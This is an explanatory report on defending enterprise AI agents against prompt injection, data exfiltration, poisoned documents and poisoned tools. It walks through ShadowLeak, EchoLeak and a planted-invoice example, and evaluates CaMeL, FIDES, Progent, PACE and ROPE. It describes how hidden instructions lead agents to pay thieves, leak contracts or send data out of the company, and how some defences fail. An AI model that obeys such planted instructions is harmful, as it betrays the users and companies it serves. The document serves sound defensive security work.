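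The experiments used three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and invented user data in an isolated environment. The hidden behaviour appeared in more than 94% of the questions meant to trigger it. With triggers of two or more words, it appeared in at most 0.3% of unrelated questions. Scores on a standard conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%, so a company that tested the model for quality would probably not notice the hidden behaviour.

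Two widely used filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did not prevent the leak because they checked the passages returned by searches, while the stolen data was in the outgoing requests. The result therefore doesn't measure how well either product would perform if it inspected the requests. Zhang and Pei also estimate how much an attacker could collect over a long conversation, but those figures are modelled upper bounds that assume a cooperative user.

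Scanning emails, documents or tool descriptions would not help here, because the attack doesn't depend on any of them. Zhang and Pei recommend, but did not test, restricting where agents can send requests, inspecting the arguments, and preventing an agent that has read private memory from freely contacting the network.

### Requests that leave from the provider's servers

A company can check outgoing requests only if they cross a network it controls. In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which reads sources and writes a report on them. Users could connect the agent to their Gmail accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that began with an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked for research on their inbox, the agent read the email, found personal details in another message, encoded them, and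 sent them to the attacker's server.

ShadowLeak displayed nothing to the user, and its request left from OpenAI's computers, so the user's employer could not have seen it by monitoring the company's laptops and office connections. In EchoLeak, the data left through the user's own browser, whose security rules could have blocked it.

Early versions of the attack failed because the agent refused or other restrictions blocked the request. The final version succeeded in all of Radware's repeated tests, although Radware doesn't say how many it ran. The company reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September, and SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reported the fix. The theft was a demonstration by researchers, and Radware sells products for protecting agents. The fix closed this route, but any company that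 uses a hosted agent still relies on the provider to control where the agent can send data.

### What checks on arguments can establish

Whoever runs the agent can inspect every call before it goes out. Some properties of the arguments are easy to check by rule.

| Property | What a check can establish | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Type and format | The amount is a number, and the recipient is a valid email address | A valid address that belongs to the attacker |
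| Destination | The recipient or website is on an approved list | Private data sent to an approved recipient who shouldn't have it |
| Size | The message is no longer than a set limit | A short secret, such as a password |

Type checks use the tool's schema. A narrow schema, which allows few values for each argument, also limits how much data can leak. If a field accepts N different values, one call can carry at most

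log₂ N bits

through that field. A delivery-status field with four permitted values carries at most 2 bits. An eight-digit account number needs log₂ 10⁸, or about 27 bits, so it doesn't fit. A 200-character message made only of letters and spaces can carry 200 × log₂ 27, or about 951 bits, which is room for 35 account numbers. Companies should therefore use fixed choices instead of free text where they can. Some tools can't work that way, because an assistant that writes to suppliers has to be able to write sentences.

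None of these checks can determine whether the user wanted this data sent. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to tell Halden that the payment is on its way. The assistant could send a message with the amount and the date, or one of the same length that also includes the price a rival foundry has offered. Both have a valid format and go to the same approved address. The second could cost the company a lot of money, but it would be correct if a purchasing manager had decided to use the rival's price in a negotiation.

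A stricter filter could block any argument that contains text from the user's prompt or from private files, but Jia and colleagues point out that tools often need that information to work. For example, the payment tool can't pay Halden without an account number from a private file. A policy that tracks where each argument came from can make finer distinctions, but the data doesn't record what the clerk intended.

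The application could ask the clerk for approval. Lan and colleagues argue that requiring approval for every request would remove much of the benefit of an agent, and that users often can't tell whether a technical-looking request is legitimate. Their objection is strongest for web requests, which can number in the hundreds and mean little to most people. It is weaker for a message to a supplier, because a clerk who sees the full text before it is sent has a good chance of noticing a rival's price in it.

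## Enforcing security outside the model

Nobody can review everything an agent does, although a clerk may notice a rival's price in a message before it goes out. An alternative to human review is to assume that planted text will sometimes mislead the model, and let ordinary software decide which of the model's actions run. This software is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same decision for the same call under the same policy.

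### Principles from older security research

Narisetty and colleagues trace this approach to work from the 1970s. A 1972 study for the US Air Force required a reference monitor to check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, the natural place for one is between the model and its tools. Checking every access is difficult, though. In EchoLeak, the data left through the address of an image in the answer, so a monitor that checked only tool calls would have missed it.

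Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. To pay Halden's invoice, the pump company's assistant needs to search the mailbox, make one payment and send one message. It doesn't need to open the board papers, so a monitor can block any call to open them without judging why the model made it.

Kenneth Biba's 1977 work on integrity includes a rule that low-trust data may not authorise a high-trust action. If this rule were strictly enforced on an agent, reading a single untrusted email would lower the agent's own level of trust and stop it from paying anyone afterwards. Practical designs therefore try to let an agent use the information in an email without letting the email control the agent's actions.

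### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts, which would handle the clerk's request as follows.

1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short Python program that finds Halden's invoice, pays it if it is due, and sends a message.
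2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount, the due date and the account number.
4. The interpreter records that these values came from the email. Before each tool call, it checks them against a security policy.

If the email also contains a hidden request to forward supplier contracts, the request has no effect, because the planning model finished the program before the email was opened and no step in the program touches the contracts. The email can still affect values in the program, such as the account number, and which branch runs, so the policy has to cover both.

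Suppose the invoice is forged and contains a thief's account number. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy that CaMeL applies to the payment tool in AgentDojo, the simulated test environment. The recipient must come only from the user, and the recipient must be allowed to see all the details of the payment. The thief's account number came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the call.

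The same policy blocks Halden's genuine invoice, because that account number also came from an email. Xiang and colleagues point out that the policy can also be too loose. In their example, a user asks an agent to repay Joe for a bouquet from a named shop. The agent looks up the price online, and hidden text on the page raises it. The policy allows the inflated payment because the recipient came from the user.

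The pump company could instead have the program take the account number from its supplier records, and write a policy that accepts those records as trusted. A forged invoice could then change the amount, but the money would still go to Halden.

CaMeL's drawbacks seem moderate on AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of tasks using OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

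### FIDES

Information-flow control means labelling data by trust and secrecy, and using the labels to decide where the data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data has a trust label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces x and y, the result takes the more cautious label of each kind:

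trust(x, y) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose only the finance director and the purchasing manager may read the board memo, and only the purchasing manager and the clerk may read the Halden contract. A summary of both documents may then go only to the purchasing manager.

FIDES also labels the context window. Once an untrusted email enters it, FIDES must treat everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, because nobody can tell which words influenced the model. To avoid this, FIDES puts untrusted tool results into variables and shows the model only their names. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a quarantined model about it. Unlike in CaMeL, the agent chooses its steps as it goes, and the model may open a variable if it has to. Opening one makes the context untrusted, which limits what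 the agent can do next.

FIDES applies two main policies:

- **Trusted action:** a call with serious consequences runs only if the decision to make it is trusted, along with every argument that has to be.
- **Permitted flow:** data may go out only if all the recipients are allowed to read it.

For the forged invoice, the model decides to pay before any untrusted text has entered its context, so the decision is trusted. But the account number is stored in a variable labeled "untrusted", and the payment tool requires a trusted recipient, so the check fails and the payment doesn't run. A policy for messages could be looser, requiring a trusted address but allowing untrusted text in the body.

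Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without policies. Hiding untrusted data in variables reduced this to 21, and enforcing the policies reduced it to zero. AgentDojo had scored a few more attacks as successful, but on inspection these were harmless or miscounted, such as calls that a policy had blocked. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

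| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Policies made the ordinary agent nearly useless on Slack tasks, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent. FIDES did better with a better model, completing 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 instead of 41%.

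The zero is more informative than a zero from a filter on the same benchmark because it follows from the labels and policies. If the labels are right, rewording the attack wouldn't change it.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy of rules about tool calls, without labels on data. Each rule names a tool and allows or forbids calls whose arguments meet certain conditions, such as a payment to one particular account. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

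Writing a separate policy for every request would take people too long, so a language model drafts one from the user's request. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval.

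The clerk's request doesn't contain an account number, so the first policy might allow only the mailbox search. After the agent reads the forged invoice, the policy model may propose allowing a payment to the thief's account. The solver classifies this as an expansion, and Progent asks for approval. Progent doesn't record that the account number came from an email, so it relies on the approver to notice. The company can also write permanent rules, such as one that forbids payments to accounts outside its supplier list.

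On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task completion. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion in this test to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the model that wrote the policies. The 1.0% is a good measured result, but Progent's formal guarantee doesn't explain it, because the guarantee applies only when somebody can refuse an expansion. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

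Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can target the policy model because it reads raw outside text. Shi and colleagues had tested three such attacks with automatic approval and found that they raised attack success only slightly.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks. Filters had also looked strong in such tests before attackers adapted to them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security vendor LaunchSafe tested Progent against an attack written with knowledge of the defence. The planted text presented the malicious action as a routine step that already had permission, to try to get the policy model to allow it.

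| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but this is weak evidence of its security. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the instruction less forceful to the agent. They tried only one handwritten template and did not use an automated search for better wording. They also did not try to reach the attacker's goal using only calls that the policy already allowed, as a skilled attacker might.

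The test was also small, with eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, and it used a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the policies. In the office workspace environment, no attack succeeded even without a defence. In the other two, attacks succeeded on average about 39% of the time without Progent, 6% with it, and 4% with it under the adaptive attack. Progent cut task completion in the workspace from 56.3% to 28.5%, with no measured gain in security. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

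LaunchSafe builds products on this approach, so it has a commercial interest in the result. However, its researchers claim only that the result is consistent with such defences being harder to break than filters.

### CaMeL with several agents

Some applications have one coordinating agent that passes work to specialised ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that running CaMeL inside each agent doesn't protect the whole system.

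They built a system with a database agent, a coordinator and a notification agent, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator handled this text only as variables, so it didn't affect their plans. But the coordinator then wrote the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

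Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it with five models, using 949 attacked tasks for each.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
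| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When each agent had its own CaMeL defence, all the successful attacks used the gap between agents, which supports the diagnosis. But the attacks rarely worked against the newer models even with no defence, so the benchmark can't show how much a defence would help those models.

The tests also ran without any security policies. They show that planted text couldn't add steps to a plan, but not that the values in the plan were safe. Without those policies, a forged account number would reach the payment tool unchecked.

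On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. These losses may therefore keep shrinking as models get better at writing plans.

### PACE

CaMeL and FIDES trust the descriptions of the tools they use, so neither was designed to stop tool poisoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, published in October, describe a monitor for agents that may also read hostile tool descriptions. It runs two checks just before each call:

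- **A path check** looks for a recorded route by which untrusted or protected data could reach an unsafe action. For the forged invoice, there is a route from the email to the payment.
- **An authority check** compares the effects of the call with what the user's request permits, including its purpose, arguments and budget. The permissions come only from the request, so text in an email can't widen them.

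Li and colleagues tested PACE with three models. On AgentDojo, the most effective group of attacks succeeded 48%, 99.8% and 100% of the time against the undefended models. With PACE, the rates were 0%, 5.1% and 8.1%. On MCPTox, the benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, PACE kept the attack success rate below 3% for all three models. Across eight benchmarks, task completion fell by less than three percentage points compared with no defence. An adaptive search succeeded on 21 of 30 cases without a defence and on none of the 30 with PACE. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

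However, the version Li and colleagues tested lacks the full formal guarantee, because it can restore a call that the path check has blocked if the authority check approves it. An experiment on a subset of cases suggests why they allowed this. The path check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack but reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. The authority check alone also stopped every attack and left completion at 64.6%. They acknowledge that the full combination showed no additional security benefit. The simpler check of whether the user authorised an action seems to provide most of the protection.

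They also reran older defences. Up to 36% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and 24% to 40% of attacks succeeded against FIDES on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. By contrast, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports no successful attacks on WASP against Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES.

Differences in the policies, the labels or the way each team counted success could explain the gap. Researchers who propose a new defence also have less reason to tune the older ones. The reruns are weak evidence against either design, but they suggest a company shouldn't expect the published protection unless it configures the system carefully.

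### Tasks that depend on untrusted content

These defences work best when the user's request already determines what the agent should do, but often it doesn't. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to fix failing software tests. It can't know which files to change until it has read the error messages, and each repair may produce new errors. A plan written in advance can't cover every case, and a preset policy may stop the agent from reading the log file it needs to diagnose the fault.

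Much of this drawback doesn't show up in standard benchmarks. Xiang and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as requiring the agent to revise its plan or policy.

FIDES partly addresses this problem by restricting what the quarantined model can return. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. The quarantined model can read the email and return only "yes" or "no". A planted instruction might produce the wrong answer, but a "yes" or "no" can't contain a new command. The quarantined model can then extract the date and the names into fixed fields. Costa and colleagues didn't include these restricted answers in their main tests, so the benefit is mostly theoretical so far.

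The most promising reply comes from Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*. Their system leaves the agent free to change its plan, and controls where the sensitive values in its tool calls may come from. Depending on the request, it may accept a value from three places:

- the user's own request
- an authenticated source that the user named, such as email from a verified address
- protected records that outsiders can't edit, such as the user's past transactions

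In ROPE, a language model chooses the rule for each value after reading only trusted input, and ordinary software enforces that rule. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay what Halden's email says, ROPE can accept an account number sent from Halden's verified address and reject one sent by an impostor.

Ma and colleagues compared the defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, using GPT-4o-mini. The undefended agent completed 46.7% of tasks without attacks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks and reduced attack success to 0.3%. Progent completed only 6.7%, although it had reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo.

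ROPE can't help when the source the user chose is itself compromised, such as a supplier's hacked mailbox or a README file that an attacker has edited.

### Approval fatigue

When a policy doesn't determine whether a call is safe, the system usually prompts the user to approve it. People who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, asks the user to approve every call that does more than read data, and a long task may contain dozens of these calls.

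Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of approval requests by asking the user to endorse data instead of approving each call. If an untrusted email contains a to-do list with ten items that each need a tool call, an agent that has read it would need ten approvals. Prudentia can instead ask the user once to endorse the email. FIDES then labels it as trusted, and all ten calls can go ahead. Prudentia also tells the model about the policies so that it can plan around them.

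On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across all completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 24.3% for an agent that needs approval for every consequential call.

These request counts come from simulations in which Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve the harmless requests and stop the attacks. It is still unclear whether real users decide better when they see fewer requests. Each decision also matters more, because a clerk who endorses an email also endorses any paragraph hidden in it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users where the data came from and how the system has labelled it, but leave the design of such a screen to future work.

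Progent also prompts the user rarely, since only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. But each prompt is about a rule for tools and arguments, which many office workers would struggle to judge. For a payment, a plain question such as "Pay £4,180 to an account that isn't in our supplier records?" would probably work better than either.

Approval is also a chance to catch mistakes that no attacker caused. A model can misread a request or invent a figure, and the resulting call may satisfy every policy.

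### Wrong labels at the source

A system that tracks trust depends on its first labels being correct. Most designs treat whatever the user types as trusted, so if the clerk pastes a paragraph from a stranger's email into the request, any instructions in it become trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so if a developer forgets to label one tool's results, the system trusts them and gives no error message. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, though it would block more legitimate work until somebody fixed the labels.

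ROPE takes labels from security checks that companies already use. Email systems can verify a sender's address, and a bank's transaction log is hard for outsiders to alter. A message is not trusted merely because its text names Halden as the sender. Developers still have to decide which fields are protected, and they can get this wrong. For example, a payment reference in the bank's log may contain text that the payer wrote.

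### Misleading text

A monitor can stop an action, but an attack that produces a false answer may not involve one. If a poisoned wiki page gives Halden's terms as 90 days and the assistant repeats this to the clerk, there is no suspicious tool call to block. CaMeL and Progent both exclude such attacks from their scope.

Costa and colleagues note that one email could cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary of several emails. A stricter policy could block the sending of any text that depends on untrusted data, but it would also prevent the assistant from sending summaries of ordinary email.

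Xiang and colleagues propose having a language model write a small checking program for each step. If the step is to find a company's quarterly revenue, for example, the program would accept only a number from the right cell of the right table. This could stop a sentence planted in the surrounding text from changing the answer. They haven't tested the idea, and it wouldn't catch a false number in the cell.

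### Indirect leaks

Private information can also leak without the agent copying it anywhere. Suppose a policy stops the assistant from sending outsiders anything based on board papers, and Halden emails to ask whether its contract will be renewed. If the assistant normally answers such questions but refuses this one, Halden can guess that the board has discussed the contract.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's creators demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. One came from steps that ran or didn't run depending on private data, and the other from an error the attacker could trigger. PACE's refusals are visible in the same way. FIDES prevents agents from copying protected data directly to the wrong people, but an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues argue that closing this gap completely would mean forbidding almost every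 outward call once an agent had read anything private. They note that web browsers accept a similar compromise.

Their best defence of the compromise is that each leak gives away little. A visible yes or no carries at most one bit, so an attacker would need about 27 such answers to learn an eight-digit account number. That is reasonable protection for a long document or a password, but a single answer could reveal whether the board plans to drop Halden.

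## Controls for each stage of the pipeline

A rule against sending money to account numbers from strangers' emails works only if the software can check where each number came from. The pipeline has to record the source when the email arrives and keep that record attached to the number until the payment is made. Most controls depend on an earlier stage in this way, so a company can't choose them one at a time.

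### Documents and the vector store

Admission control decides which documents may enter the knowledge base. It is the main protection against false documents, and it also catches some hidden instructions. Besides filtering the text, the company needs a provenance record for each document. For a wiki page about Halden's payment terms, the record could contain:

- the page's address and version
- the account that last edited it, and when
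- a hash of the text
- the list of people who may read it
- a trust level based on the source

Every chunk and embedding made from the page should carry this record or a link to it. The company can then set a rule that payment terms come only from the contracts folder, which excludes the false page giving 90 days, however well it matches the question. The rule needs reliable identities from the systems where documents originate, so it is little use if staff share a login. It also doesn't catch a trusted editor's mistakes or cover emails that the assistant fetches through a tool.

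The next control protects the vector store from thieves who copy embeddings and from intruders who bypass admission by writing to the database directly. Only the ingestion program should be able to write to the store. Read access should be as strict as for the source documents, so this control needs the access lists collected at ingestion. According to AWS, customers of its knowledge-base service can choose an outside vector database, but encryption of the stored data then depends on that provider's features. This control doesn't restrict anyone who is allowed to search the store.

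### From search to prompt

Checking authorisation at search keeps passages out of the prompt if the user isn't allowed to read them. This requires a current access list on every chunk. It doesn't protect against false pages that everyone may read, or prevent a user from piecing together secrets from permitted answers. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes a warning from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, that attackers may also infer things about other customers' documents in a shared store, even when the system checks who is logged in.

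The next control is trust labels, which come in two kinds. Tags in the prompt mark untrusted text for the model. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that such marking can make injection harder. However, tags alone made no difference to the small model in Lan and colleagues' test. The other kind stays in ordinary software, where planted text can't change it. Both kinds need the provenance record. The software label has no effect unless a later control reads it, and neither kind helps when a trusted source is wrong.

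Developers should also keep passwords and access keys out of the prompt. According to SC Media, OWASP advises them to assume that users can discover system prompts and tool schemas.

### Tools, calls and outgoing traffic

Vetting protects against malicious tools. The company checks who runs a server, reads its tool descriptions and stores a fingerprint of each. Vetting works only if the tool and its updates come from a trustworthy source. It doesn't detect changes to a server's program if the description stays the same.

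Checks on tool calls are the main protection against hidden instructions that try to trigger an action. A reference monitor compares each call with a policy, as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent do in different ways. Depending on the design, it needs the user's request, the labels on the arguments and the approved tool schemas. It can still let through harmful content in a permitted message, and it can't catch a false answer that involves no call.

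David C recommends a policy from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from paying Halden once it had opened the invoice. The pump company could have one component read the email and return an amount and a due date, and another pay the account in the supplier records.

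Limits on outbound traffic stop data from going to unapproved destinations, but only if they cover every route out, including images in answers, which EchoLeak exploited. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP suggests a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which networks and internal services the model can reach. Data can still leave through an approved service that forwards it elsewhere.

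### Logs

Logs help the company notice an attack and work out what it affected. For each request, the assistant should record the question, the identifiers and versions of the retrieved passages, the fingerprints of the tool descriptions, every call with its result, any approvals, and the answer. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. For example, four blocked payments to unknown accounts in one morning deserve attention even though no money was sent.

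A full log is also another store of private data. The log of the clerk's request would contain a contract clause and Halden's bank details. Natanzi and Tang include insiders with access to logs among the attackers they consider, and list separation of duties as a defence. In practice, the person who runs the assistant shouldn't be able to edit its logs. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends retrieval logs that nobody can alter.

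Unalterable logs make it hard for a company to erase a customer's data on request. The company can reduce this problem by logging document identifiers instead of full text, but it then has to keep old versions of its documents so that it can look up what the model read.

### Removing bad content

Suppose the company discovers that the wiki page with the 90-day figure is false. It should first hide the page from searches, then find everything derived from it. Software can trace these items through the provenance records by starting with the false page and adding anything derived from an item already found, until there is nothing left to add. The result might be three chunks with their embeddings, 12 cached answers, a note in the assistant's memory and an email to Halden.

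AWS's service keeps a table of chunk records, which it uses to decide what to insert, update or delete each time it synchronises with the source files. If a source file is deleted, its chunks stay in the vector store until the next synchronisation. Temporary data from an ingestion job can last up to eight days after the job finishes. The table covers only the vector store, so the company needs its own records for cached answers and the assistant's notes.

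The set A can also grow too large, because once the false page has entered the context window, anything the model writes later in that conversation might depend on it. Deleting everything in A could destroy many correct notes, so a person may need to review them. The company can replace a stolen password, but some harm is permanent, such as a competitor learning Halden's prices.

The table below rates the nine controls against the main classes of attack. "Main" marks the most effective control against an attack, "part" marks a control that helps partially, and "after" marks one that helps mostly after the attack has happened. The ratings are judgements based on separate tests of individual controls.

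| Control | Stolen embeddings | Extraction through questions | False documents | Hidden instructions | Malicious tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and provenance | – | – | Main | Part | – |
| Vector store protection | Main | – | Part | Part | – |
| Authorisation at search | – | Main | – | Part | Part |
| Trust labels | – | – | Part | Part | Part |
| Tool vetting | – | – | – | – | Main |
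| Checks on calls | – | – | Part | Main | Part |
| Outbound limits | – | – | – | Part | Part |
| Logging | After | Part | After | After | After |
| Removal | – | – | After | After | After |

### One planted email

A thief sends the pump company an email that looks like Halden's invoice, with the correct amount of £4,180 but the thief's account number. Lower down, the email contains an instruction in white text to send copies of supplier contracts to an outside address. The clerk tells the assistant to pay the invoice and let Halden know. Unless a control stops it, the model pays the thief and sends the contracts. Each row of the table shows what happens if only that control works.

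| Only working control | Payment to the thief | Contracts sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Admission, store protection or tool vetting | Goes through, because the email arrives through a genuine mailbox tool | Goes through |
| Authorisation at search | Goes through | Limited to contracts the clerk may read |
| Trust tags in the prompt | Perhaps less likely | Perhaps less likely |
| Checks on calls | Blocked, because the account isn't in the supplier records | Blocked, because the clerk didn't ask for it |
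| Outbound limits | Goes through, because the assistant has to reach the bank | Blocked, unless the address is approved |
| Logging | Recorded | Recorded |
| Removal | Money may be gone | Copies can't be recalled |

Two controls can stop the contracts from leaking, but only the check on tool calls reliably stops the payment. The payment therefore needs a second control, such as human approval whenever the account is new.

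A second barrier is worth much less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose that the call check and the approval rule each fail 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of cases. But both use the supplier records to decide whether an account is new. If a thief has already altered those records in 2% of cases, both barriers fail at least 2% of the time, eight times as often. The person who approves new accounts should therefore phone the supplier on a number the company already had, instead of relying on the same records.

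If the assistant also saves the thief's account number in its memory, the note should record that the number came from the stranger's email. The check on tool calls can then reject the number in later payments.

### Where the research is thin

Xu and colleagues' survey covers 135 studies that appeared by the end of April 2026, of which 64 are on attacks, 56 on defences and 15 on evaluation. It counts each attack or defence once, at the first point where it acts.

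| Point in the pipeline | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored content, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 1 | 21 |
| Private content (extraction attacks, access and privacy defences) | 16 | 19 |

The first stage is even shorter of defences than the count of four suggests, because only D-RAG and *Proof-Carrying Answers* deal with provenance and admission. The other two, RAGForensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a bad answer back to stored passages after the damage is done.

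However, some of the 38 attacks may be covered by defences counted at another stage. RobustRAG, for example, limits the effect of planted passages but counts as a defence in the prompt, because it acts there. The counts also depend on the experts' selection. They kept 132 of 552 eligible works and added three. A different panel would have chosen differently, but probably not enough to remove a tenfold gap.

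Defences also tend to assume an attacker with narrower aims. In many studies the attacker knows the target questions in advance. In 31 of the 64 attack papers, however, the attacker tries to influence answers to future questions they haven't seen, or to extract records whose contents they don't yet know. Only two of the 56 defences, DP-SynRAG and SEAL-Tag, address such aims, and both mainly protect private data. The other 54 aren't designed to stop a false page that biases every answer about Halden. A rule about sources may help, because it applies to every question.

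Xu and colleagues propose that a "surface-complete" defence must have an explicit control at each of the four points in the table. Under their standard, researchers must also test each control separately against an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its secrets, such as keys. Separate tests matter because one strong control can hide the failure of the others. A call check that blocks every planted instruction reduces the overall attack success rate to zero, even if the ingestion filter catches nothing.

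The standard also changes what researchers measure. For attacks on future questions, they should report the shift in answers across many questions, and for extraction, how much of the store the attacker recovered and how many questions it took. Few of the surveyed defences had been tested against an attacker who knew about them; RobustRAG and RAGShield are the notable exceptions. The survey specifies a shared test system but doesn't include the software to run it. It covers only retrieval, so a company that uses outside tools needs more than these four controls.

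For tools, *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) maps 49 attacks on MCP systems to six layers. Each attack has a primary layer, the earliest place it can be stopped, and a secondary layer that limits the damage if the first defence fails. For a "rug pull", in which an approved tool later becomes malicious, the primary layer is the registry that distributes tools. But a registry can check only the tool as submitted, so the application has to detect the later change.

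They then judged which attacks each of 13 defences could address. Most inspect tools before use or monitor them while they run. Ten of the 13 covered no attacks on the network connection between application and server. At the application layer, the highest coverage by any one defence was only 38% of attacks. Only one defence covered memory poisoning, and none covered control-flow hijacking, in which misleading intermediate results cause an agent to make a different sequence of calls.

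These percentages are based on what each product's design should allow it to do, not on tests against attacks. The paper's two coverage tables are also inconsistent. The summary table lists ToolHive, a product for deploying MCP servers, as covering every attack at the registry layer, but the attack-by-attack table lists it as covering none. The exact figures are unreliable, though both tables show little protection for the network connection. The argument for the application layer is stronger, because the application has access to the tool schemas and the planned call before anything irreversible happens. The pump company also controls that layer.

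### What official guidance covers

OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for language model applications ranks vector and embedding weaknesses eighth. The entry covers embedding inversion, poisoned data and leaks between users. It recommends access controls inside the store, retrieval logs, checks on sources and tags on data. These match several of the controls above. The entry gives no procedure for removing poisoned content and everything derived from it.

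A new edition replaced that list in August 2026. Vector and embedding weaknesses fell to ninth, while excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Prompt injection stayed first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because companies defend against it so heavily that few clean cases become public. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom used the method. Either way, OWASP sensibly advises assuming that planted text will eventually fool the model, and restricting what the model can do and where its output can go.

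OWASP (2025) has a separate list for agents, which uses EchoLeak as an example of its first risk, "agent goal hijack". The other entries include tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, and memory and context poisoning (Giskard, 2025). According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, the memory entry also covers poisoned retrieval stores. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to turn such advice into controls that act while an agent runs.

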